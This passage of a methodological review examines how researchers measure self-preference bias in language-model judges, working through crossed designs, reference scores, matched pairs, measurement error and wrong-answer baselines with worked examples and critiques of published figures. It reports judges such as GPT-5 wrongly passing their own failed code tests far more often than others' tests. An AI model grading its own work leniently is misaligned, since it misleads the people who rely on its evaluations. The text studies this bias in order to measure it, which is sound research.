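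*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related model for ratings on an ordered scale, with terms for the judge, the author and each combination of the two. The paper demonstrates the model only on simulated data. Because the combination terms don't have to average zero, the data alone don't determine how much of a high score comes from the author and how much from the combination. The double comparison avoids this ambiguity because it cancels the author's effect.

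### What the interaction can mean

A positive interaction shows that a judge likes its own answers more than other judges do. It doesn't show which of them is wrong.

The outside judges have preferences of their own. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-grade 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The table shows how much more each judge favoured a company's models than the human voters did, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

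| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 |

Suppose a researcher without human votes wants to know whether Claude Opus 5.5 favours Anthropic's models. The lift is 0.211 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the outside judge and −0.144 with GPT-6 Luna. Luna is an extreme case, since it ran with its reasoning turned off and hardly agreed with the voters, but without the votes the researcher might not notice that.

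The largest number in the table is Luna's preference for a competitor, so judges and authors can interact strongly without being related. A judge's interaction with its own family should therefore stand out from the interactions between unrelated judges and authors, not just differ from zero. Awuni and colleagues checked this by shuffling the family labels, and the true labels gave a larger lift than 96.2 percent of the shuffles. With only four families, the test could hardly have given a much clearer result. Their estimate also depends on which judges are on the panel. Removing the Qwen judge lowers it from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any one of the others raises it to between 7.1 and 9.1.

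A crossed design without human votes identifies only how much an LLM judge favours an author relative to the rest of the panel, so a preference that all the judges share doesn't appear in the interaction. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. Without the votes, this would have looked like lower quality. Such shared tastes may be common. According to Han and Kim, an analysis by Arena, the company that runs the website, found that even when twelve LLM judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely noise in single votes, but the LLM judges' verdicts alone aren't enough to estimate how much.

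Even a reliable interaction may reflect a defensible standard. Suppose a company trains its models to mention rare but dangerous diagnoses. The models will include these diagnoses in their own answers and reward other answers that include them, while other judges may find the same answers alarmist. This produces a positive interaction, even though the company's judge would give another model's answer the same credit for listing the same diagnoses. Whether this counts as bias depends on the grading criteria, and if these put safety first, the other judges are wrong.

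But different standards don't always lead to self-preference. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) compared judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character. A shared standard produces an interaction only if it affects both what a model writes and what it rewards. Awuni and colleagues found one such property, the text's predictability to the judge, which was associated with much of the family effect.

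Differences in competence between judges can also produce an interaction. The unbiased judge described earlier recognised good answers on easy questions but guessed on hard ones, where its own model mostly failed. It approved 66 percent of its own answers and 50 percent of the rival's, although half of each were good. An outside judge that approves 90 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones on every question would approve 50 percent of both sets. The crossed design would then show a lift of 0.16 for the first judge, even though it has no bias, because the outside judge can detect mistakes that the first judge can't.

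## Adjusting for quality with reference scores and matched pairs

In a crossed design, the verdicts alone can't show which judge is right. To decide, researchers can choose an outside measure of quality, called a reference score, and treat it as the truth. Exact answers and unit tests, which the next section covers, can provide nearly perfect references. For essays, advice and most other open-ended work, the reference has to come from people or other language models, and it will contain errors.

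Researchers usually hold quality fixed with such a score in one of two ways. They can subtract the score from the judge's verdicts, or include it in a regression as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, and count only the part it doesn't explain as bias. Alternatively, they can compare only answers whose reference scores are nearly equal.

### The DBG score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract. Their DBG score is the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" judge, which stands in for the truth. They assume that a judge's choice between its own answer and a rival's depends on the quality gap δ and the judge's bias b. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), so the score is

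DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

In practice, this is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. The gold verdict was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The main judges under test were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. They compared answers to 500 tasks from each of three datasets, in both presentation orders.

The gold verdict can resolve disagreements between judges that a crossed design leaves open. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the Llama model gave Qwen's answers 50.0 percent. The gold judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5 percent, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5.

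Small models had the highest DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, perhaps because they judge more accurately.

An inaccurate judge can get a high DBG score without any bias. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50 percent. If they deserve only 8 percent, its DBG score is 42 points. A model with half a billion parameters may well be close to this case. Roytburg and colleagues address this by comparing how a judge treats its own poor answers with how it treats a similar model's poor answers.

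The DBG score also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A bias of b = 0.2 adds 5 points to the win rate when the answers are equally good, but only 1.4 points when the judge's answer would win 92 percent of the time without the bias. A strong model can therefore have a low DBG score because its win rate has little room to rise.

To check the gold verdicts, people compared 100 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the larger model a win rate of 63 percent, and the gold judges gave it 66 percent. People and the gold judges agreed on 74 percent of the pairs, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance at these win rates. Two sets of verdicts can therefore produce similar win rates and still disagree on many individual pairs.

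Those disagreements matter even if the errors are random. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 90 percent of the time and each gold verdict has an 80 percent chance of being right. The gold win rate will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A perfect judge would then have a DBG score of 16 points.

### How random error turns quality into bias

The mediation formula has the same weakness. In the original worked example, the total effect was 0.16 and the natural direct effect was 0.10. The table shows what happens if the reference sometimes misclassifies answers, at the same rate for both authors and for good and bad answers, and independently of the judge's verdict.

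| Answers the reference classifies correctly | Adjusted direct effect | Adjusted indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0.124 | 0.036 |
| 80% | 0.141 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.000 |

The 90 percent row can be derived from 100 of the judge's own answers, 70 good and 30 bad. The reference labels 66 of them "good" (63 good answers and 3 bad ones) and 34 "bad" (7 good answers and 27 bad ones).

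The judge approves 75 percent of its own good answers and 45 percent of its bad ones. Its approval rate is therefore (63 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.45)/66 = 0.736 for the answers labelled "good" and (7 × 0.75 + 27 × 0.45)/34 = 0.512 for those labelled "bad".

Half of the other author's answers are good, and the reference also labels half of them "good", because its errors cancel out. The mediation formula therefore weights the two approval rates equally, which gives 0.5 × 0.736 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.624. Subtracting the other author's approval rate of 0.50 leaves 0.124.

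The extra 0.024 comes from a difference in quality that the reference failed to measure. The adjustment should have lowered the share of good answers from 70 to 50 percent, to match the other author. But some answers labelled "bad" are good, so the adjustment lowers the share only to 58 percent. The judge approves its good answers 30 percentage points more often than its bad ones, so the remaining 8-point difference in the share of good answers adds 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 to the apparent bias. If the reference labels answers at random, the adjustment removes none of the quality difference, and the whole gap looks like bias.

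Researchers in other fields have also had to deal with measurement error in mediators. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which random error in a continuous mediator made the mediated effect look too small. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* describes a study of antipsychotic drugs and deaths in which the mediators were medical events that could be missing from the records. When the analysis allowed for missing events, some of these events explained a larger share of the difference in deaths. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that measurement error has received much less attention than confounding.

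Random error in the reference moves the estimate towards the total effect, so it can understate bias as well as exaggerate it. It understates bias when the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, which can happen if the judge's model is the weaker author. If we exchange the two authors' shares of good answers in the example, the total effect is 0.02 and the true direct effect is 0.08. A reference that is right 90 percent of the time then gives an estimate of 0.058.

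Regression has a similar error. If the reference score is the true quality plus random noise, then

estimated self-bias = true self-bias + β × (1 − r) × (quality gap)

Here β is how strongly the judge responds to true quality, and the quality gap is the average quality of the judge's own answers minus the average quality of the others' answers. The reliability of the reference, r, is the share of the variation in one author's scores that reflects real differences in quality.

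Human references can be quite unreliable in this sense. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, averaged only 0.28. The researchers note that such measures can be misleading when most scores are high. But raters can then agree often without distinguishing well between answers, and the regression depends on those distinctions.

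If the reliability of one rater is roughly 0.28, the standard formula for averages gives the mean of three raters a reliability of 3 × 0.28/(1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54. With β = 1 and a quality gap of 0.04, random error alone would produce an apparent self-bias of (1 − 0.54) × 0.04 = 0.018. Many of the biases in the study were only about 0.02. A later sensitivity analysis can test how large this error would have to be to change a conclusion.

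### Pairs of nearly equal answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matches answers of similar quality instead. Twenty models each answered 100 tasks. Two reference judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each of the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The reference score is the average of the two judges' overall scores. Two answers to the same task count as equally good if their reference scores differ by at most 0.25.

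Each of the twenty models then judged pairs of equally good answers, one its own and one by another model. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For the baseline, they used pairs of equally good answers by two other models, designated one answer as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it both times. The bias score is the rate at which the judge chose its own answer minus the baseline rate.

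They also tested whether each model could judge at all, with 100 pairs whose reference scores differed by at least 2.5 points. These are the results for five of the twenty:

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Bias score | Correct on clearly unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
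| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Even models that judged quality accurately could be biased. Thirteen were right on at least 80 percent of the clearly unequal pairs, and of these, six had bias scores above 0.08, four had scores below −0.08, and three fell in between.

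The test of judging ability is valuable because a bias score near zero can also come from a useless judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so its verdicts could reveal hardly any preference.

The scores by task type are less reliable. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 has an overall bias score of 0.124, but scores of 0.336, 0.466 and 0.540 on the three task types that make up 86 percent of the questions. The other 14 percent could hardly pull the average down that far, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

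### What the baseline can't remove

Yang and colleagues' formula doesn't support their claim that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for length or style. They reason that these preferences affect pairs both with and without the judge's own answers, but the formula includes every pair of other models twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, that counts as a success for one target and a failure for the other. The baseline is therefore always half the rate at which the judge makes consistent choices, whatever style it prefers.

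Suppose a judge always prefers bulleted answers and, when both or neither have bullets, chooses each answer half the time. It uses bullets in 80 percent of its own answers, and the other models use them in 20 percent of theirs. Its answer is the only one with bullets in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of pairs, and the two answers have the same format in 32 percent. It therefore chooses its own answer in 64 + 16 = 80 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 50 percent. The bias score is 0.30, nearly as high as LongCat-Flash-Chat's, although the judge would favour bulleted answers from other models just as much.

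The bias score may still be a reasonable estimate of the direct effect of authorship, which includes such tastes in style, but it doesn't isolate a preference for work because it is the judge's own.

The baseline corrects for inconsistent choices only if the judge is equally consistent on both kinds of pair. A judge that favours neither side, but chooses consistently on 80 percent of other models' pairs and 60 percent of its own, gets a bias score of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The score would avoid this problem if it were how often the judge chose its own answer in both orders minus how often it chose the rival's in both orders.

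### Regression to the mean in matched pairs

Two answers with equal reference scores may still differ in quality. The two reference judges had a rank correlation of 0.658, and their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. That difference is more than twice the 0.25-point threshold for calling two answers equal.

The resulting errors don't cancel out if one author is better than the other. Suppose the judge's model averages 8.5, a rival averages 7.5, and both score 8.0 on one question. Because 8.0 is low for the judge's model and high for the rival, the reference judges may have underrated the first answer and overrated the second. The true quality of each answer is therefore likely to be closer to its author's average than the score is, an effect known as regression to the mean.

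If we treat 0.658 as the reliability of one reference judge, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.79. The best estimates of true quality are then 8.5 − 0.79 × 0.5 = 8.1 for the stronger author and 7.5 + 0.79 × 0.5 = 7.9 for the weaker. The "equal" pair has an expected quality gap of (1 − 0.79) × 1.0 = 0.21, the same term that distorts a regression. The stronger judge looks biased if its verdicts reflect this difference.

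A narrower threshold doesn't help, because the gap remains when the two scores are identical. Yang and colleagues found that LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias score was 0.336 with identical reference scores and 0.266 with a threshold of 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score stayed negative, between −0.228 and −0.196. These checks show that the results don't depend on the choice of threshold, but they provide little evidence about errors in the scores.

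Regression to the mean is probably too small to explain the largest biases. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer 87 percent of the time when the gap was at least 2.5 points. If its choices follow the curve σ, it should pick the better answer about 54 percent of the time when the gap is 0.21. This would add roughly 0.04 to its bias score. That is far less than 0.307, but it is half of the 0.08 threshold that Yang and colleagues use to separate biased judges from objective ones. They also found no clear correlation between the models' average quality and their bias scores, which is further evidence that regression to the mean doesn't explain the overall pattern.

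A human check gives some support to the matching. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by perceived quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8 percent of the time. The researchers chose difficult cases near the threshold. But the agreement rate covers both kinds of pair, while the bias scores use only the pairs classified as equal, so it doesn't show how many of those the experts would also have called equal.

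### The answers that matching leaves out

Each model had 1,900 possible pairs with the other 19 models' answers. Between 1,004 and 1,396 of these met the threshold, so matching discarded 27 to 47 percent of the pairs. The discarded pairs are those whose answers differed most in quality, so matching can't measure how the judge treats its own answers in those cases.

In the worked example, the judge adds 0.15 to the approval rate of its own bad answers and 0.05 to that of its good ones. Suppose the other author's answers are good 90 percent of the time, independently of whether the judge's are. Then both answers are good on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of questions and both are bad on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 percent. Even with a perfect reference, matching keeps only 66 percent of the questions, and both answers are good on 95 percent of those.

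The average direct effect in the matched pairs is then about 0.055. This is lower than the natural direct effect at either author's quality (0.06 for the other author's and 0.08 for the judge's) because matching removes almost all the bad answers, where the judge is most biased.

### References that share the judge's preferences

So far the errors in the reference have been random. If they depend on authorship, they can hide bias or create it.

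Suppose a reference judge is related to the judge under test and labels 10 of that judge's 30 bad answers "good", but makes no other errors. In the worked example, the estimated direct effect falls from 0.10 to 0.081, because some of the favouritism is wrongly attributed to answer quality. If the reference is instead related to the other author and labels 10 of that author's 50 bad answers "good", an unbiased judge that approves 70 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones will appear to have a bias of 0.04.

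Researchers usually try to prevent this by choosing reference judges from other model families, but the judges are often still related to the models being tested. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reference while testing two Gemma 3 models, which Google also makes. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the matching will pair them with answers that are actually better, and the Gemma models' bias scores of 0.181 and 0.152 will be too low. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested a Gemma model with a Gemini model among the gold judges.

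Unrelated models can also share preferences. If the judge and the reference both reward long answers, the reference will count length as quality, and the adjustment will remove the effect of length from the estimated bias. If the reference agrees with the judge on every answer, the adjusted direct effect is zero, however biased the judge is. Choosing the reference that agrees most with the judge is therefore a bad idea.

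Adding reference judges has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges removes only a third of the error variance, and no number of judges can remove more than half. The gold verdict in the DBG score relies on the judges' individual biases being small or averaging out, but preferences that the judges share don't average out.

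### Separating quality from shared confounders

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to build a better reference score from judges whose errors are correlated. It treats the judges' scores as the result of hidden quality and hidden confounders shared by several judges, such as a preference for long answers.

For numerical scores, the method starts with the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances between judges. It splits this matrix into two parts:

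precision matrix = S − L

S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and represents direct links between particular judges. L is a matrix that a few hidden factors can generate, and its main directions show how strongly each factor affects each judge. The method treats the strongest direction as quality and uses it to weight the judges' scores.

A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups and analyzes the products of three scores, one from each group. These products can sometimes distinguish quality from a confounder when correlations between pairs of judges can't.

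Across six scoring datasets, CARE had a lower error than majority voting, simple averaging and two other methods. At most, it cut error by 26.8 percent relative to majority voting, and on that dataset it cut error by about 9 percent relative to a simple average. On Chatbot Arena, it matched the human votes 58.0 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for a simple average, so the reference was still far from perfect.

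Zhao and colleagues tested whether their method separates the factors correctly by adding two human raters and two simple programs that responded to length or keywords to a panel of ten LLM judges. One program dominated a separate factor, as they had hoped. But the factor they identified as quality was linked much more strongly to some of the LLM judges (up to 0.80) than to the two people (about 0.34). Those LLM judges may have measured quality more consistently, but a preference shared among them but not with people would produce the same pattern.

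The statistics can't settle this without further assumptions. The version for numerical scores requires the hidden factors to be independent and to affect the judges in clearly different patterns. It also requires either that quality be the strongest factor or that some human ratings be available to identify which factor is quality. In a simulation where most of the scores depended on a confounder, this version's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. The version with three groups remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct groups and some labelled examples. It requires the groups to be independent once quality and the confounder are known, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data.

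It is also doubtful that quality and style are independent when the aim is to measure authorship bias. Authorship affects both, so a strong author's style will tend to accompany good answers. The version with three groups allows this correlation, but the version for numerical scores doesn't. If all the judges also like that style about as much as they value quality, style and quality will affect their verdicts in the same pattern, and only evidence from outside the panel, such as human ratings, can separate the two factors.

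## Tasks with checkable answers, and judges that fail on hard questions

For some tasks, a program can compute the reference score without people or other language models. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, run code on test inputs, or search a text for forbidden commas. These checks measure correctness with very little error and don't depend on any judge's tastes.

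In practice, a program may not find the answer in a model's response. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which tests reasoning models on exam questions, found that fixed rules could extract a final answer in only 74.1 percent of runs on questions with whole-number answers. The benchmark therefore uses GPT-5 to compare each answer with the key. Where the rules worked, GPT-5 agreed with them 99.31 percent of the time. Comparing an answer with a key is much easier than judging it without one, so this agreement doesn't show that GPT-5 is a good judge in general.

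### Why researchers look at wrong answers

Once correctness is known, some verdicts are plainly deserved and others plainly aren't. Roytburg and colleagues express a judge's overall bias, the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate they deserve, as

bias = (1 − A) × H − A × (1 − L)

A is the share of questions on which the judge's answer deserves to win. L is the judge's average probability of choosing its own answer on those questions, and H is the same probability on the rest. The first term measures undeserved credit, and the second measures merit that the judge failed to recognise.

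The two terms can cancel, as in the earlier example of a judge with a 70 percent win rate. Researchers therefore now study H separately, under names such as "harmful self-preference".

Chen and colleagues measured self-preference in 11 judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and a set of Python exercises (MBPP+). To classify the judges' choices, they used only questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. If both are right, the judge may reasonably choose on style, and if both are wrong, there is no correct choice.

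On these questions, when the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was the correct one 97 percent of the time in mathematics, 84 percent on MMLU and 85 percent in code. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 52, 33 and 53 percent.

These percentages are a poor measure of impartiality, however. A model might be right on 97 of the 100 questions where only one author is right. If it always chose its own answer without reading either, 97 percent of its choices would still count as legitimate.

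The harmful rate is more informative. It measures how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but had higher harmful rates. On MMLU, the rate rose from 30 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to 73 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The trend was similar in mathematics and weaker in code.

The highest figure, 86 percent for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, is unreliable. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents: 100 percent against five of them and about 50 percent against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The five weaker opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each 100 percent figure probably comes from only a few problems.

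The published tables also conflict. For mathematics problems against Phi-3.5, they show that all of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were legitimate, but also that it chose its own answer every time it was wrong. These results can't both be true under the paper's definitions. The two measures may treat ties differently. If so, Chen and colleagues' comparison of the 86 percent with the judge's overall rate of 55 percent for choosing itself is also misleading.

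A harmful rate also lacks a comparison. Similarly, the judge's 45 percent approval rate for its own bad answers in the worked example means little without its 30 percent rate for the other author's bad answers.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues compare how lenient a judge is with its own answers and with those of other models. For each model, they take the criteria that its answers fail and calculate how often the judge marks them as met. They then divide this overestimation rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with both.

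Twelve models served as both authors and judges. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its answers failed just 32 criteria, and it wrongly passed seven of them. Ratios were generally higher when judges compared answers in pairs than when they checked criteria.

The differences were larger on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a unit test and the judge decides whether a program passes it. The data cover 177 problems and 5,685 tests. Here are five of the judges:

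| Judge | Accuracy on all tests | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Other families' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | +16.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | +15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | +19.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −1.8 |

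GPT-5 can be 97 percent accurate as a judge and still have a ratio of 20 because its own programs rarely fail. They failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged 128 of those as passes. It gave about 68,000 verdicts across all twelve authors, so those 128 mistakes lower its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

GPT-5's ratio is large mainly because the denominator is tiny. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed the same share of its own failed tests as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it was also lenient with other models. The differences in the last column are closer to a controlled direct effect. Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on that measure, although its ratio is close to 1.

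The effect on a model's score also depends on how often its programs fail. GPT-5 gains about 2 points in pass rate by judging its own failures more leniently than other families'. Llama 4 Maverick, which failed 37 percent of its tests, gains about 7. Maverick's ratio of 1.34 therefore distorts a benchmark table more than GPT-5's ratio of 20.

On HealthBench, where the reference is a majority vote of judges, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71. When Pombal and colleagues removed the tested judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose to 1.26 from 1.00, which had made it look impartial.

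### What a panel of judges changes

Pombal and colleagues also let five judges, one from each family, decide by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no individual change was significant.

The remaining ratio of 4.18 is hard to explain as GPT-5's self-preference. A majority needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families must have made the same mistake. It seems more likely that GPT-5's failures are difficult for any judge to spot. The panel's ratio for Llama 4 Maverick's programs was 0.48, which suggests that Maverick's failures are unusually easy to spot. Maverick's own ratio of 1.34 may therefore understate its bias.

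Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to accurate panel members, citing a regression in which more accurate judges had higher ratios. The regression doesn't establish that explanation, because its outcome is the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's ratio.

### One cause of bad answers and bad verdicts

The confounding by competence described earlier can produce a high harmful rate without any favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem and guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time, so its expected harmful rate is 50 percent even if it is impartial. If it instead repeats its mistake when judging, the rate may reach 100 percent.

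Looking only at wrong answers makes this worse, because it selects the questions on which the judge is least competent. This selection may also help explain why the harmful rate rises with ability. A weak model's failures include careless slips it can catch on a second reading, while a strong model fails mostly on problems it misunderstands.

Pombal and colleagues' ratio has the same weakness, because its two error rates come from different questions. GPT-5 can solve most of the problems that weaker models fail, which helps it spot their mistakes, but it lacks this advantage on the problems it fails itself.

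They first checked this by grouping answers according to how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them. About 65 percent of GPT-5's failed tests were on answers that the judges assessed correctly less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent of Gemma 3 4B's. In the two hardest groups, which contained most of GPT-5's failures, its ratio was still about 14. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the harder of these groups, so difficulty could account for most of its apparent bias there.

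The second check used only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparison model had failed. GPT-5 was still more likely to pass its own program than the comparison model's, by a factor of 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 for GPT-oss-120B, and 12.3 for Qwen 3 235B. The intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5) but exclude 1. Differences in which tests the models failed therefore don't explain GPT-5's leniency toward its own programs, though its failing programs may still look more convincing than the others.

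### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues build the same idea into a test for pairwise judges. For each question that the judge should lose to a reference model, the test has four steps:

1. Show the judge its own inferior answer and the reference model's better one, in both orders, and record the average probability that it chooses its own.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that reference answer.
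3. Put each of these in place of the judge's answer and record the probability that the judge chooses it. If there are several substitutes, average the results.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The average difference over all such questions is the surplus the judge gives its own answers. Because the judge, the question and the better answer stay the same, any general inability to judge that question affects both probabilities. If the two inferior answers are equally plausible, the surplus is a controlled direct effect with quality set to "wrong". A paired t-test compares the surplus with zero.

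Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluations. Here are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own inferior answer | Chance of choosing the substitute's | Surplus in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
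| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Most of the apparent bias disappears for the weaker judges. The baseline also changes which judges look worst. On code tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the 11 judges but the largest surplus.

The trend with ability remains after the correction. On MMLU, the surplus for the five Qwen2.5 models rises with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the larger ones. Seven of the 11 judges had a significant surplus on that dataset, but only two did in mathematics. Incompetence therefore explains much of how often judges choose their own wrong answers, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger models do so more often.

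Roytburg and colleagues also compared the entropy of the verdicts, a measure of uncertainty, and found that it was similar whether the wrong answer was the judge's own or a substitute's (a correlation of 0.85). This is weak evidence against favouritism, because entropy can stay the same while the preference reverses. A judge with a 30 percent chance of choosing an answer is as uncertain as one with a 70 percent chance.

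### What the 89.6 percent measures

Roytburg and colleagues have described the paper's best-known number in several ways. In the January 2026 abstract, they wrote that the confound "could reduce measurement error by 89.6%". On the conference page, they relate the figure to "total self-preference probability mass" in the abstract, and to the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference in the lay summary. In the current text, they write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average.

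The last description is closest to the calculation. For each judge and dataset, one can divide the chance that the judge chooses the substitute's inferior answer by the chance that it chooses its own inferior answer. Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics gives 34.1/54.1, or 63 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU gives 31.3/18.7, or 167 percent. The unweighted average over 50 combinations is 89.6 percent. Including the four results on news summaries would raise it to about 93.5 percent.

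Judges that preferred the substitute each contribute more than 100 percent to the figure, and they offset judges with a real surplus. The figure is therefore not the share of verdicts, questions or judges without bias, and it does not show that only about a tenth of reported cases involve self-preference.

A second figure, 51 percent, is somewhat more useful for that question. It is roughly the share of the 54 judge-dataset combinations that had a statistically significant surplus, although the conference abstract calls these combinations "examples". This share still depends on sample size, and some judges had only 20 to 30 usable mathematics questions.

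### Does reasoning first help?

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. The rate fell from 57 to 19 percent for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, but only from 48 to 41 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU.

Better judgment could produce this result without any change in favouritism, so the surplus is the fairer test. In Roytburg and colleagues' tables, the surplus was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and dataset, including all five on MMLU, where the raw rates mostly rose. This is more encouraging than their own account, in which they call the evidence inconsistent and describe a rise in self-preference on MMLU. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the surplus for Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points.

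Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84 percent at its default setting to 92 percent at low reasoning effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. Both can rise together because a judge's accuracy can improve faster on other models' answers than on its own.

### Plausible and implausible mistakes

The substitute method treats two wrong answers to the same question as equally bad, but one may be a near miss and the other nonsense. Suppose an impartial judge prefers a near miss to the right answer 40 percent of the time, and nonsense 10 percent of the time. If 80 percent of its own wrong answers are near misses, it will choose them over the right answer 34 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34). If only half of the substitutes' wrong answers are near misses, it will choose those 25 percent of the time.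 The judge then has a surplus of 9 percentage points for its own answers, even though it is unbiased.

This is a serious concern for strong judges, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. Roytburg and colleagues report that a judge's win rate correlates at 0.85 with the average win rate of its substitutes, so a judge and its substitutes usually have similar ability. But similar average ability doesn't guarantee equally plausible answers to a particular question.

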